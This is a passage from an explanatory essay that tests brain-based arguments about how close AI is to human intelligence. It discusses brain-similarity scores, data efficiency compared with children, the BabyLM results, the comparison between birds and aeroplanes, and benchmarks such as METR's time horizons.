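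Oota and colleagues conclude that compression harms a model's handling of grammar, word forms and connections between sentences, but leaves its similarity to the brain largely unchanged. Their detailed results are more mixed. Two of the three quantization methods mostly preserved both linguistic skill and similarity to the brain, while the third, GPTQ, tended to reduce both. Skill and similarity differed most clearly in the smallest models, with about 1 billion parameters, which kept their performance on linguistic tests but matched the brain much less well than the models with 3 billion. The largest model tested was also far smaller than models like Kimi K2, so the results don't show what happens at that size.

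AlKhamissi and colleagues compared eight language models from the Pythia family, with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with five sets of brain recordings at 34 points during training. The models' similarity to the recordings hardly changed during the first 128 million tokens. It then rose steeply until about 8 billion tokens and levelled off, although training continued to about 300 billion. Almost all of the increase therefore came in the first 3% of training.

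Over the same period, the researchers tested two kinds of ability. Formal competence means knowing the rules of a language, such as which verb form goes with a plural subject. Functional competence means using language together with knowledge and reasoning, for example to answer a science question. Similarity to the brain followed formal competence more closely than functional competence, which appeared later and kept improving after similarity had levelled off.

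At first, better next-word prediction also went with greater similarity to brain activity, but this connection faded after about 2 billion tokens of training. AlKhamissi and his colleagues link the change to models becoming better than people at predicting words.

These results may arise because the recordings came from the language network, a set of areas mainly in the left half of the brain that respond strongly to language but not to music or arithmetic. People with damage confined to these areas lose linguistic abilities but can still do mathematics and reason. This is a serious problem for the argument that resembling the brain makes a model closer to human intelligence, because a model could match the language network perfectly and still match only a part of the brain that people don't need for reasoning.

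The study also suggests why larger models had seemed more similar to the brain. A larger model usually has more units in each layer, so the linear map has more inputs and can fit the recordings better. When the researchers used only 128 units from each model, size no longer reliably predicted similarity.

### Evidence that similarity helps

If similarity contributes to ability, making a model less like the brain should make it worse at language. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested this by further training three small language models (BERT, GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model). They trained each model to keep predicting words well while removing information that could help predict a reader's brain activity. The brain recordings came from people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

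This extra training could have damaged the models in other ways, so Merlin and Toneva trained a second set in the same way but with the brain scans in the wrong order. These models kept the information that matched the brain. The two sets predicted words about equally well, but the less brain-like models did worse overall on more than 200 linguistic tests.

The result was less consistent for individual models. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama, narrowly missed statistical significance for GPT-2 with the *Harry Potter* recordings, and was inconsistent for GPT-2 with the other set. Merlin and Toneva also trained models to match the brain more closely. These models did better than the ones trained on misordered scans in every setting, but worse than the original models in some.

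*Alignment of auditory artificial networks with massive individual fMRI brain data* also reports that training sound-processing networks on brain recordings improved their performance on other tasks. It describes the gains in earlier studies as modest at best.

These experiments show that some of the information shared by models and brains is useful. That isn't surprising, since people's brains respond to the meaning and grammar of what they read, and a model needs information about both to do well on linguistic tests. Merlin and Toneva's result shows that removing shared information can make a model do worse, but to use similarity as a gauge of intelligence, we'd need evidence that models more similar to the brain are also more capable. In the same way, a student would probably do worse in an exam if they lost all the notes that matched their teacher's, but among students with complete notes,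 the one whose notes overlapped most with the teacher's wouldn't necessarily get the best mark.

There is also evidence that brains and language models process language in a similar order. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) compared 22 language models with brain recordings of three people who listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and shows when activity occurs much more precisely than fMRI. For nine layers of each model, the researchers found how long after the start of a word the layer best matched the brain's activity. Deeper layers tended to match later activity.

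They measured this pattern with a temporal score, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time when it best matched brain activity. In the Pythia family, the score rose from 0.44 for the smallest model, which could have been due to chance, to 0.96 for the largest, with 12 billion parameters. Context also raised the score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, from 0.19 when it received one word at a time to 0.93 when it also received up to 1,000 words of context.

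This is good evidence that larger models resemble the brain more closely in at least one respect. However, the temporal score can't exceed 1, and it levels off among the largest Pythia models. It averaged 0.99 across nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. If it measured closeness to human intelligence, these small models would have been almost at human level, and the much more capable models that came later could hardly score any higher.

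### What do the scores measure?

Some high scores have turned out to have little to do with understanding language. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and his colleagues tested 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, accounted for all the variation in one set that remained after allowing for noise. Taken at face value, this meant that a model too weak to write a reliable essay already matched the brain's language processing perfectly, as far as those recordings could show.

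*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) identified a problem with how the earlier researchers had divided the data. People had read short passages in the scanner, and the researchers had randomly assigned individual sentences to the fitting set or the test set. A test sentence therefore often had neighbours from the same passage in the fitting set. Brain recordings made close together in time tend to be alike, whatever the person is reading, so a model could do well by treating nearby sentences as similar, even if it contained no information about language.

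Feghhi and his colleagues built such a model, and it scored higher than GPT2-XL. That advantage disappeared when they tested on whole passages left out of the fitting. They also found that the length of each sentence and its position in the passage fully explained why untrained language models, whose weights are still random, had scored surprisingly well.

In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, the same group (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) examined all three sets of recordings in more detail. They looked at simple features such as the position of the words and the rate at which they appeared. For one set, they added a list of numbers for each word that stays the same in every context. These features accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-XL could predict in every set, and nearly all of it in one.

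The 2021 study also found that models that are better at predicting the next word match the brain better. When Hadidi and his colleagues properly separated the test data, they found this connection only if they included the simplest models, which ignore context. They stress that their criticism doesn't apply to the whole field. Many researchers avoid these mistakes. AlKhamissi and colleagues, for example, tested models on entirely new topics or stories. Studies with longer stories also often find the connection.

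*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) required much stronger evidence than a good prediction score. To pass, a model had to beat alternatives such as random numbers and its own activity shifted in time. It also had to reproduce the pattern of similarity between different brains and come close enough to the noise ceiling. Removing one kind of information from the model had to worsen its predictions in the expected places. None of the 146 overall comparisons passed. Some had looked positive by ordinary standards, but the alternatives explained the results just as well.

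Jia checked whether the tests could detect real similarity by using one set of brain recordings in place of the model. The recordings passed all nine versions of the test for a shared pattern in one dataset but none in another, so a model's failure on the second dataset is weak evidence that it doesn't resemble the brain. Jia doesn't claim that language models can never match the brain.

Some of Jia's negative results may come from how the data were prepared, which is another reason for caution. Only 35 of Jia's 414 prediction tests gave a positive correlation before any comparison with alternatives. But Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, found places in the brain where language models predicted activity better than chance in two of the three collections of recordings that Jia used.

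Paris and Finn studied which part of a model's activity produces the score. A layer of GPT-2 XL represents each word with 1,600 numbers, and they looked for a smaller set of combinations of these numbers that could predict brain activity equally well. Across six versions of language models and three collections of brain recordings, they needed only 1% to 3% as many combinations as there are numbers in the full layer, which would be 16 to 48 for GPT-2 XL. The combinations that best predicted brain activity differed from those that captured most of the variation within the model.

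Some of this predictive information was also related to how loud the speech was, even though the models had received only a transcript. Paris and Finn attribute this to a relationship between loudness and features of the words, which the models do represent. A high score can therefore partly reflect information that the model never received.

The two researchers leave open why so few combinations are enough. The recordings may be too coarse to contain more detail, or the brain may represent things that the models don't. Either way, the score depends on a small part of what the model represents, so two models could share that part and differ greatly in the rest, including whatever one of them uses to solve harder problems.

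Models can also get similar scores for different reasons. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) compared vision models with fMRI recordings of eight people looking at photographs. In some cases, a trained model and one with random weights predicted the recordings about equally well but captured different parts of the brain's response.

### Can similarity serve as a gauge?

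Current brain-similarity scores are a poor measure of how close AI is to human intelligence, because they don't consistently rise as models become more capable. In the largest comparison of vision models, similarity to the brain rose with accuracy up to a point and then fell. In language models, it levelled off while the models were still learning to reason. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model is close to human level, and a model with a low score could still be close if it does equally good work by different means.

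The scores show that networks that learn from pictures or text, with no information about brains, can end up representing some things in similar ways to brains. This is evidence that artificial networks have something important in common with brains, but it doesn't show that they work in the same way. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* explains that a model closely resembling the brain would predict its activity, but a model could also do so without a close resemblance.

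Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of a model's intelligence. When researchers calculate the noise ceiling from other people's brains, a score of 1 means the model predicts a person's brain activity as well as those other brains do. But people's abilities differ widely. A physicist and someone who failed physics at school can both follow a story on the radio, and their brains may respond to it in much the same way, so the recordings wouldn't show which of them can solve a difficult equation.

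The studies described here recorded brain activity in people and monkeys as they looked at pictures, watched films, read or listened. None recorded someone doing difficult intellectual work, such as writing software. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest comparing models with other parts of the brain, including a network that is active during many kinds of demanding tasks. That comparison would be more relevant to intelligence, but researchers would first have to test many models' abilities directly to learn which similarity scores correspond to which levels of ability. Those tests would already show how close the models were to human level.

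## Does the brain's faster learning show that AI is far behind?

Even when a language model and a brain represent sentences in similar ways, they have had very different amounts of practice. A child learns to talk from a hundred million words at most, whereas large models train on trillions. Many people take this as a sign that AI still lacks something basic:

1. People learn from far less data than AI models do.
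2. A system that needs far more data to learn is far less intelligent.
3. Therefore AI is far behind.

The argument is about data efficiency, or how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Whether people use less data depends on what counts as data and on what a model's training corresponds to in a person. The argument also assumes that a system that learns inefficiently can't become very capable.

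### Counting words

Children hear about 3 to 7 million words a year, and up to 100 million by age 12, according to Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Bigger is not always better*. Their grammar is much like an adult's by age five, after about 50 million words, according to Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. At the first paper's rate, a five-year-old would have heard only 15 to 35 million.

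The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger version of its 2026 model on 33 trillion tokens, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so

33 trillion tokens × 0.75 ≈ 25 trillion words

25 trillion ÷ 100 million = 250,000

The model was trained on about 250,000 times as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard. Someone reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need 190,000 years to read them all. Some recent models use less text. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, which is roughly 100,000 times what the child has heard.

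However, these ratios compare learners who know very different things. DeepSeek-V4 can write computer programs and answer specialist questions that no twelve-year-old could. Much of its training data went towards that knowledge rather than towards learning language. Wilcox and colleagues note that computer code made up 17% of the training data for another model, Llama 3, from 2024. A fair test of data efficiency would compare how much data each learner needs to reach the same level at the same skill.

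### Counting what children see

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre carries ten bits per second, which is only a rough guess, the two eyes together send the brain about 2.5 million bytes per second. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for about 80 million seconds by the age of five, so the total is

2.5 million bytes per second × 80 million seconds = 2 × 10^14 bytes

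At about four bytes per token, DeepSeek-V4's training text comes to 1.3 × 10^14 bytes. By this count, the five-year-old's eyes alone have taken in 1.5 times as much data as the model.

Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though, because a kitchen looks almost the same from one second to the next. Sutskever made a similar point in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he was very keen on cars at five and is fairly sure he could already recognise them well enough to drive, even though a child that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety.

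Sight also can't be the main reason children need so few words, since children blind from birth learn to talk fluently too. So people do learn language from far fewer words than today's large models read, but they don't learn from less data of every kind.

### One lifetime or all of evolution?

A newborn brain already has some abilities built in. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, before it has had time to learn how. If evolution gave animals this kind of head start, a model's training may have to replace what evolution provided as well as what childhood teaches. Including evolution greatly increases the estimate of how much computation that takes. In Cotra's forecast, a human lifetime came to 10^24 FLOP before any adjustments, and evolution came to 10^41.

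The zebra example comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, who discussed it in 2025 in another interview with Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*. He called pre-training "crappy evolution". Pre-training is the stage when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, before developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Karpathy sees it as a practical way to give a system the built-in knowledge and ability that evolution gave animals. But because the model gets these by imitating what people have written, he thinks developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals. On this view, it is unfair to compare the trillions of tokens used in pre-training with a single childhood, because pre-training stands in for evolution.

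Patel objected that evolution had to pass everything through the genome, which is far too small to describe every synapse. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Storing just one bit for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 trillion bytes, more than 16,000 times the genome's 750 million. The genome must therefore mostly contain instructions for growing a brain that can learn. Patel concluded that evolution gives us a way to find knowledge, while pre-training gives a model the knowledge itself.

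Karpathy agreed that the genome can't store a brain's connection strengths, but replied that pre-training gives a model both facts and general methods for solving problems, including ways of learning from examples. He suspects that the facts get in the way because models rely on them too much, and he would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

The genomic bottleneck leaves room for inborn skills like the zebra's, because a short rule can set a great many connections. In a network that detects edges, for example, nine weights can serve hundreds of thousands of connections. But the genome is too small to encode encyclopaedic inborn knowledge. Even at half a byte each, the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4 take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome. In this respect, the genome is more like the code that specifies a network's design and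 training method than like the trained network.

Counting everything our ancestors experienced as our training data would also be wrong. Quintin Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the animals in each generation go through many billions of learning steps and then die. What they learned dies with them, except what they taught others. Natural selection can use only one result of an animal's whole life, which is, roughly, how many descendants it left.

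The best comparison is therefore with both evolution and one lifetime, where evolution supplies mainly the method of learning and the lifetime supplies most of the knowledge. If so, people's ability to learn from few words is a real strength of the brain's method, not just a result of inborn knowledge.

### Models trained on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual contest that tests how much a language model can learn from a realistic number of words. Since 2023, researchers have competed to train the best model on at most 100 million words, or on 10 million in a harder version. About 56% of the words in the first contest's standard training collection came from speech, including film subtitles and conversations with children.

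One of the main tests, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows results that Bazin and colleagues collected. GPT-BERT, the best model they found, learns both to fill in missing words and to predict the next word.

| Who or what took the test | Words in training | Score on BLiMP |
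|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual people | | About 90% |
| Twenty people's combined answers | | 96% |

On this test, a model trained on about as many words as a child encounters comes close to an individual adult. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) shows that some models in the 2025 contest did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens. Most of those tokens can't have been necessary for learning the grammar that BLiMP tests. The difference between GPT-2 and GPT-BERT also shows that models can learn more from the same number of words when the methods are better.

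These models do much worse on some rules that children master. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, although "is" comes earlier. Models trained on transcripts of conversations with children failed to prefer the rule that people use. On a test of constructions like this, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% overall. It hardly did better than chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

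Other abilities seem to need more text too. On a test of everyday knowledge where guessing would get 50%, models in the 2025 contest scored below 60%. In a separate study presented at the same workshop, models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at noticing when someone breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant.

The contest only roughly matches the conditions in which children learn. The models receive text already divided into words, whereas a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound. The models can also go over the same text many times. The first winner made hundreds of passes through its training text, though Wilcox and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within the first 20. The organisers later set a limit of ten. But children can ask questions and see what people are talking about.

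Attempts to make training more like childhood have had mixed results. Arranging the text from simple to complex hasn't consistently helped. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP, a test of grammar, whether they learned from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take results like these as evidence that models and children learn in different ways.

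Adding pictures hasn't closed the gap either. In 2025 the best model trained on both text and images averaged 55.8 on the language tests, against 63.0 for the best text-only model, although the organisers think the design of the contest may have held the image models back. We also don't know how well the findings apply to other languages, because the early contests used only English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a contest that adds Dutch and Chinese.

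### Learning a new task

Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's former teacher, thinks it is a mistake to compare people with untrained networks. In a 2023 panel discussion, recorded in CBMM's *Research on Intelligence in the Age of AI*, he said that people used to compare how much an MIT student and an untrained network could learn from the same small amount of data, even though only the student had years of earlier learning to draw on. When a large language model and the student both face a new task, he said, there is "not nearly so much difference in statistical efficiency".

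Hinton was referring to few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its instructions, without any change to its weights. For example, a user can show a model three customer complaints sorted by department and ask it to sort a fourth. The BabyLM results support his point that this ability depends on earlier training. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test their small models this way but found that the ability doesn't develop reliably with so little data. They cite a 2022 study in which the parts of a network needed for few-shot learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times the number of words a twelve-year-old has heard. So some of the training data that makes large models look like inefficient learners helps them learn later tasks from only a few examples.

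Two years later, Sutskever told Patel that models are "dramatically worse than people" at generalising, which means applying what they have learned to new cases. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first. A teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours is more like the second student.

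Evolution might explain why a young driver learns so quickly, because our ancestors needed good eyesight and coordination for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Sutskever argues that if people learn these quickly and reliably too, the brain probably has a better general method of learning than AI does. He takes the brain as proof that machines could also have such a method, unless neurons do much more computation than researchers think.

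This is a good reason to doubt that evolution's head start fully explains the brain's faster learning. It isn't conclusive, because people invented mathematics and programming languages for other people to use, so these subjects may suit human brains especially well. Hinton would also point out that the student who practised for only 100 hours had already spent many years learning other things.

Hinton and Sutskever could both be right, because a model might learn a new task from few examples yet make odd mistakes when the task changes slightly. Sutskever's evidence was a programming assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. Models behaved that way in 2025, and they have since become much better at programming. Neither he nor Hinton gave measurements in these conversations. To settle the disagreement, researchers could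 give trained people and trained models the same unfamiliar task and materials, then test both on variations that neither had seen.

### Learning after training

A person who learns something at work on Monday can usually still use it on Friday. Karpathy complained in 2025 that you can't tell a model something and expect it to remember. A model's weights stop changing after training, and information from a conversation stays in a temporary memory that is normally lost afterwards. Learning that continues while a system is in use is called continual learning.

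Karpathy compared a model's weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and its temporary memory to what a person has in mind at the moment. A model's answers about a chapter of a book are often only roughly right, but they improve a lot if you paste in the chapter. According to Patel, the 70 billion weights of a Llama 3 model store about 0.07 bits for each token of training text, whereas its temporary memory uses about 320 kilobytes for each token it is working on, 35 million times as much.

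Storage space isn't the same as learning, however. On very long texts, DeepSeek-V4 uses a tenth of the temporary memory that the company's previous model needed, yet it is the better model, which means much of that space was unnecessary. DeepSeek-V4 can hold a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. A child hears that many words in six weeks to three months. A million tokens may be all the memory a model needs for a task that takes an afternoon. For a job that takes years to learn, the model would have to keep notes and look things up, or its developers would have to train it again. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions learning during use only as a topic for future research.

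### When slow learning limits ability

A system can learn less efficiently than people and still outperform them once trained. AlphaGo Zero needed about five million games to learn Go, whereas a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play only about 180,000. The program learned far less efficiently than any professional player, but it became much better than all of them. Patel likewise told Sutskever that models were already better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding, although people still seemed better at learning.

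Needing more data doesn't make a system less intelligent. If it did, AI would have been moving away from human level in recent years. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and DeepSeek-V4 trained on more than twice as many, yet DeepSeek-V4 is far more capable.

Inefficient learning also matters less for a machine than for a person, because a company can train a model once and copy it as often as it likes, while every child has to learn to read from the beginning. If 250,000 people use DeepSeek-V4, its training data comes to about 100 million words per user, the same amount that a twelve-year-old has learned from.

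Human-level AI has to do what people can do, but it doesn't have to learn language from as few words as a child does. An inefficient learner can compensate with more practice where data is plentiful or a computer can produce more, as it can with games or programs it can check automatically.

AI's inefficient learning becomes a limit when there isn't enough data. Sutskever noted that the supply of text for pre-training is finite, so developers can't keep improving models just by adding more of it. Some skills also have few examples to learn from, such as translating a language with little written material or investigating a disease that only a dozen people have had. Robots can practise in simulations, but Sutskever thought that developers were still far from being able to train one in the real world to learn a new skill as fast as a person.

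Learning quickly is also part of many jobs. Sutskever pointed out that people start work without much of the knowledge they need and learn as they go. He would aim for something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who can learn any profession, rather than a system that already knows them all. Patel guessed that new researchers at Sutskever's company become useful within about six months. An AI system that needed thousands of examples of each problem these researchers face could not do the same, because most of the problems would not come up that often. But a system that had already learned enough from other sources might need only a few examples, even if it had read 250,000 times as many words as a child.

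## Does working differently from a brain mean falling short of it?

AI learns from far more data than a child does, and it differs from the brain in many other ways. Some people count these differences as shortcomings, and the usual reply is a comparison with flight. Birds showed that something heavier than air can fly, but the first successful aeroplanes had propellers and fixed wings. Aeroplanes now fly faster and carry more than any bird. So a machine can do at least one thing an animal does, flying, without copying the animal.

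### Birds and aeroplanes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) compared common objections to AI with those a sceptic could have raised to flying machines in the late 1800s.

| Objection to human-level AI | Matching objection to flying machines |
|---|---|
| Brains probably don't learn by the method that trains artificial networks | Birds flap, but the machines have propellers and fixed wings |
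| A map of neurons and connection strengths may leave out important chemistry | A drawing of bones and muscles may leave out how air moves between feathers |
| Brains can reassign their parts after an injury | Birds can grow new feathers |
| Brains learn from less data, and nobody knows why | Birds soar for long distances without flapping, and nobody knows how |

The differences in the right-hand column were mostly real, and people learned to fly anyway. Kokotajlo thinks that many arguments against expecting AI soon have the same form:

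1. The brain has some property X that seems important to how it works.
2. Nobody knows how to give AI this property, and evolution took a long time to produce it.
3. Therefore advanced AI is not near.

He objects that brains would have such properties even if human-level AI were easy to build. If a simple artificial network ten times the size of a brain were enough, the burdens of energy use, childbirth and a long childhood would still have led evolution to smaller, more intricate brains with some behaviour built in. Natural selection was already acting on millions of animals, so clever extra circuits could evolve with few additional resources. Some of the brain's complexity may also serve to make animals pursue food and mates rather than to make them more capable.

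The rule for updating odds shows how little the brain's intricacy then tells us:

new odds that AI is near = old odds × (chance of an intricate brain if AI is near ÷ chance of an intricate brain if AI is far)

Suppose we start with even odds that human-level AI is near, and think an intricate brain is 95% likely if it is near and 99% likely if it is far. Learning that the brain is intricate changes the odds to 0.95 to 0.99, so the probability that human-level AI is near falls only from 50% to 49%. The brain's intricacy can't support optimism either, because it is almost equally likely in both cases.

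To make a better argument, a sceptic would have to show that AI can't reach human level without property X and that researchers won't soon find a way to provide it. Kokotajlo sketched an argument of this kind about data efficiency. He called it a good argument but wasn't persuaded, partly because he suspected that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly from birds' energy efficiency or control in the air. Aeroplanes turned out not to need a bird's energy efficiency. They did need control, but engineers worked out how to provide it.

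### Flight is easier to judge

Kokotajlo also applied the comparison to timing. He guessed that powered flight became possible when engines could produce as much power for their weight as a bird's muscles. He then looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found it was close to this level. Figures that a research assistant collected for other engines also fitted the pattern. He concluded that the decade in which powered flight arrived depended on engines, though insight and experiment determined who flew first. For AI, the corresponding quantities might be the size of a network and the length of its training. If so, human-level AI might arrive within a few years of the first brain-sized network trained for a human lifetime.

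He called this weak evidence, which seems right for a single example. Nuclear fusion suggests the opposite. The sun shows that fusion works, and physicists have long known roughly how hot and dense the fuel has to be, but after decades of trying nobody has built a commercial fusion power station. The milestone for AI is also vague. GPT-4's training took about 20 lifetimes' worth of computation, but if one parameter counts as one synapse, DeepSeek-V4 is at most a sixtieth the size of a brain. Depending on the measure, developers either passed the milestone years ago or haven't reached it.

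A bigger problem is that flight has one clear measure and intelligence has many. In 1903 the Wright brothers' machine left the ground under its own power and stayed up long enough to convince people. But human-level AI has to match people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If success in flight had meant matching birds at nearly everything they do in the air, aircraft might still fall short after more than a century. A jumbo jet can carry 400 people across the Atlantic, which no bird can do, but it can't land on a branch or chase an insect through a wood.

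The comparison is therefore good evidence that a machine can reach a particular goal by its own methods, but much weaker evidence that a machine built this way will match an animal at everything.

### When does a missing part matter?

Some sceptics point to things that brains do and AI does badly, often including lasting memory, learning on the job, motivation and bodily skill. For each of these, we need to know whether the work requires it and whether something else can supply it. A bird gets both lift and thrust from flapping, but an aeroplane gets lift from fixed wings and thrust from an engine. An aeroplane also can't heal as a bird can, but mechanics repair it, so the substitute doesn't have to be part of the machine.

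We can learn what a part of the brain does from injuries to it. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still reason and hold a conversation, but he could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him. Yet a brain that develops without a part can sometimes work surprisingly well. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had no cerebellum, where most of a person's neurons normally are. She could walk and talk, though unsteadily. An AI system never had a hippocampus, so we can't infer its limits from Molaison's injury.

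Memory is the most persuasive item on the list, but a language model can partly make up for its fixed weights by saving files and rereading them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes how an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate AI agents for eight days, and the resulting system starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and file storage. Files and notes evidently supplied the memory this project needed. They may be a poor substitute for the memory of an employee who has spent ten years at a company and knows why earlier plans failed, because much of that knowledge isn't in any file.

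Learning on the job raises the same difficulty, since a model can only look up lessons that have been recorded. Motivation is harder to assess. Hunger and curiosity make animals act without instructions. A language model has no hunger, but a user can give it a goal, and its training has rewarded it for reaching goals. That may be enough for assigned work. But a scientist also has to decide which questions are worth years of effort, and telling a model to "do something important" doesn't give it the judgement to choose them.

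### The embodied Turing test

Bodily skill is the item that neuroscientists have developed furthest. In 2023 Anthony Zador and a large group of colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave as skilfully as a real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. In Turing's original test, a machine passes if a person exchanging written messages with it can't tell it from a human. Zador and his colleagues wanted AI research to concentrate less on language and games and more on abilities that people share with other animals and that have evolved over more than 500 million years.

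AI is still weak at many of these. In November 2026 the company Artificial Analysis released a test in which language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot, while separate software keeps it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 71 points out of 100. All nine models could steer the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts they put only five dishes in a rack.

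Some of this weakness may come from how the model is connected to the robot. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, researchers asked Astra to stand three bottles upright, and it succeeded in five of ten attempts. They then gave the same model better control software, which let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once. It succeeded in all ten attempts, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, though ten attempts is a small sample. Models are also getting better at controlling robots. On another test, with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for the previous version, according to Hindustan Times.

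Loading a washing machine isn't an intellectual task, so a system that can't do it could still be human-level AI in the sense used here. The failure would matter if abstract thought had to be built on bodily skill, as it was in our own evolution. The mathematics that AI produced in the autumn of 2026 makes that hard to believe, at least for mathematical thought.

### Famous proofs and coffee mugs

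In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. He also notes that other proofs have continued to appear and that Google has begun to produce them too.

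Models of the same generation still make mistakes with questions like "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" This question comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026). They wrote 544 questions about text and pictures that most people find easy, in groups of four closely related ones. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions, the average for these five fell to 86%.

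The fall is less mysterious than it looks. A model that is right 97% of the time, and makes its mistakes at random, will get four answers in a row right about

0.97^4 ≈ 89%

of the time. Occasional slips could therefore account for much of the difference. They still matter in practice, because a company can't leave a model alone with a job if every thirtieth simple step goes wrong.

Across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers were to questions about things the models had to see. More time to reason helped far less with these questions than with those about text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues chose their starting questions partly because each one had been answered incorrectly by at least one of five models from the spring of 2026. The exam therefore measures AI where it is known to be weak, and its scores don't show how models do on easy questions in general.

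ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests, also focuses on problems that people find easier than AI does. François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Language models did very badly for years, until OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% in December 2024. The organisers have since introduced two harder versions, and the latest consists of small games without instructions. If designers keep choosing tasks that AI can't yet do, each new test will show a gap when it comes out, however capable AI has become. The gap is real, but its size depends partly on how they chose the tasks.

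### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR measures AI against a scale of human working time. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. Skilled people first attempt each task, and the time they take becomes the measure of its difficulty. Then a model attempts the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve to its results. One way to write the curve is

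chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's "time horizon" and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance. If β is 1, it has an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
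|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last estimate could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks and failed too few to show where its limit was. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned readers not to rely on measurements above 16 hours.

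A time horizon averages very different results. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. How long a task takes a person is therefore only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model.

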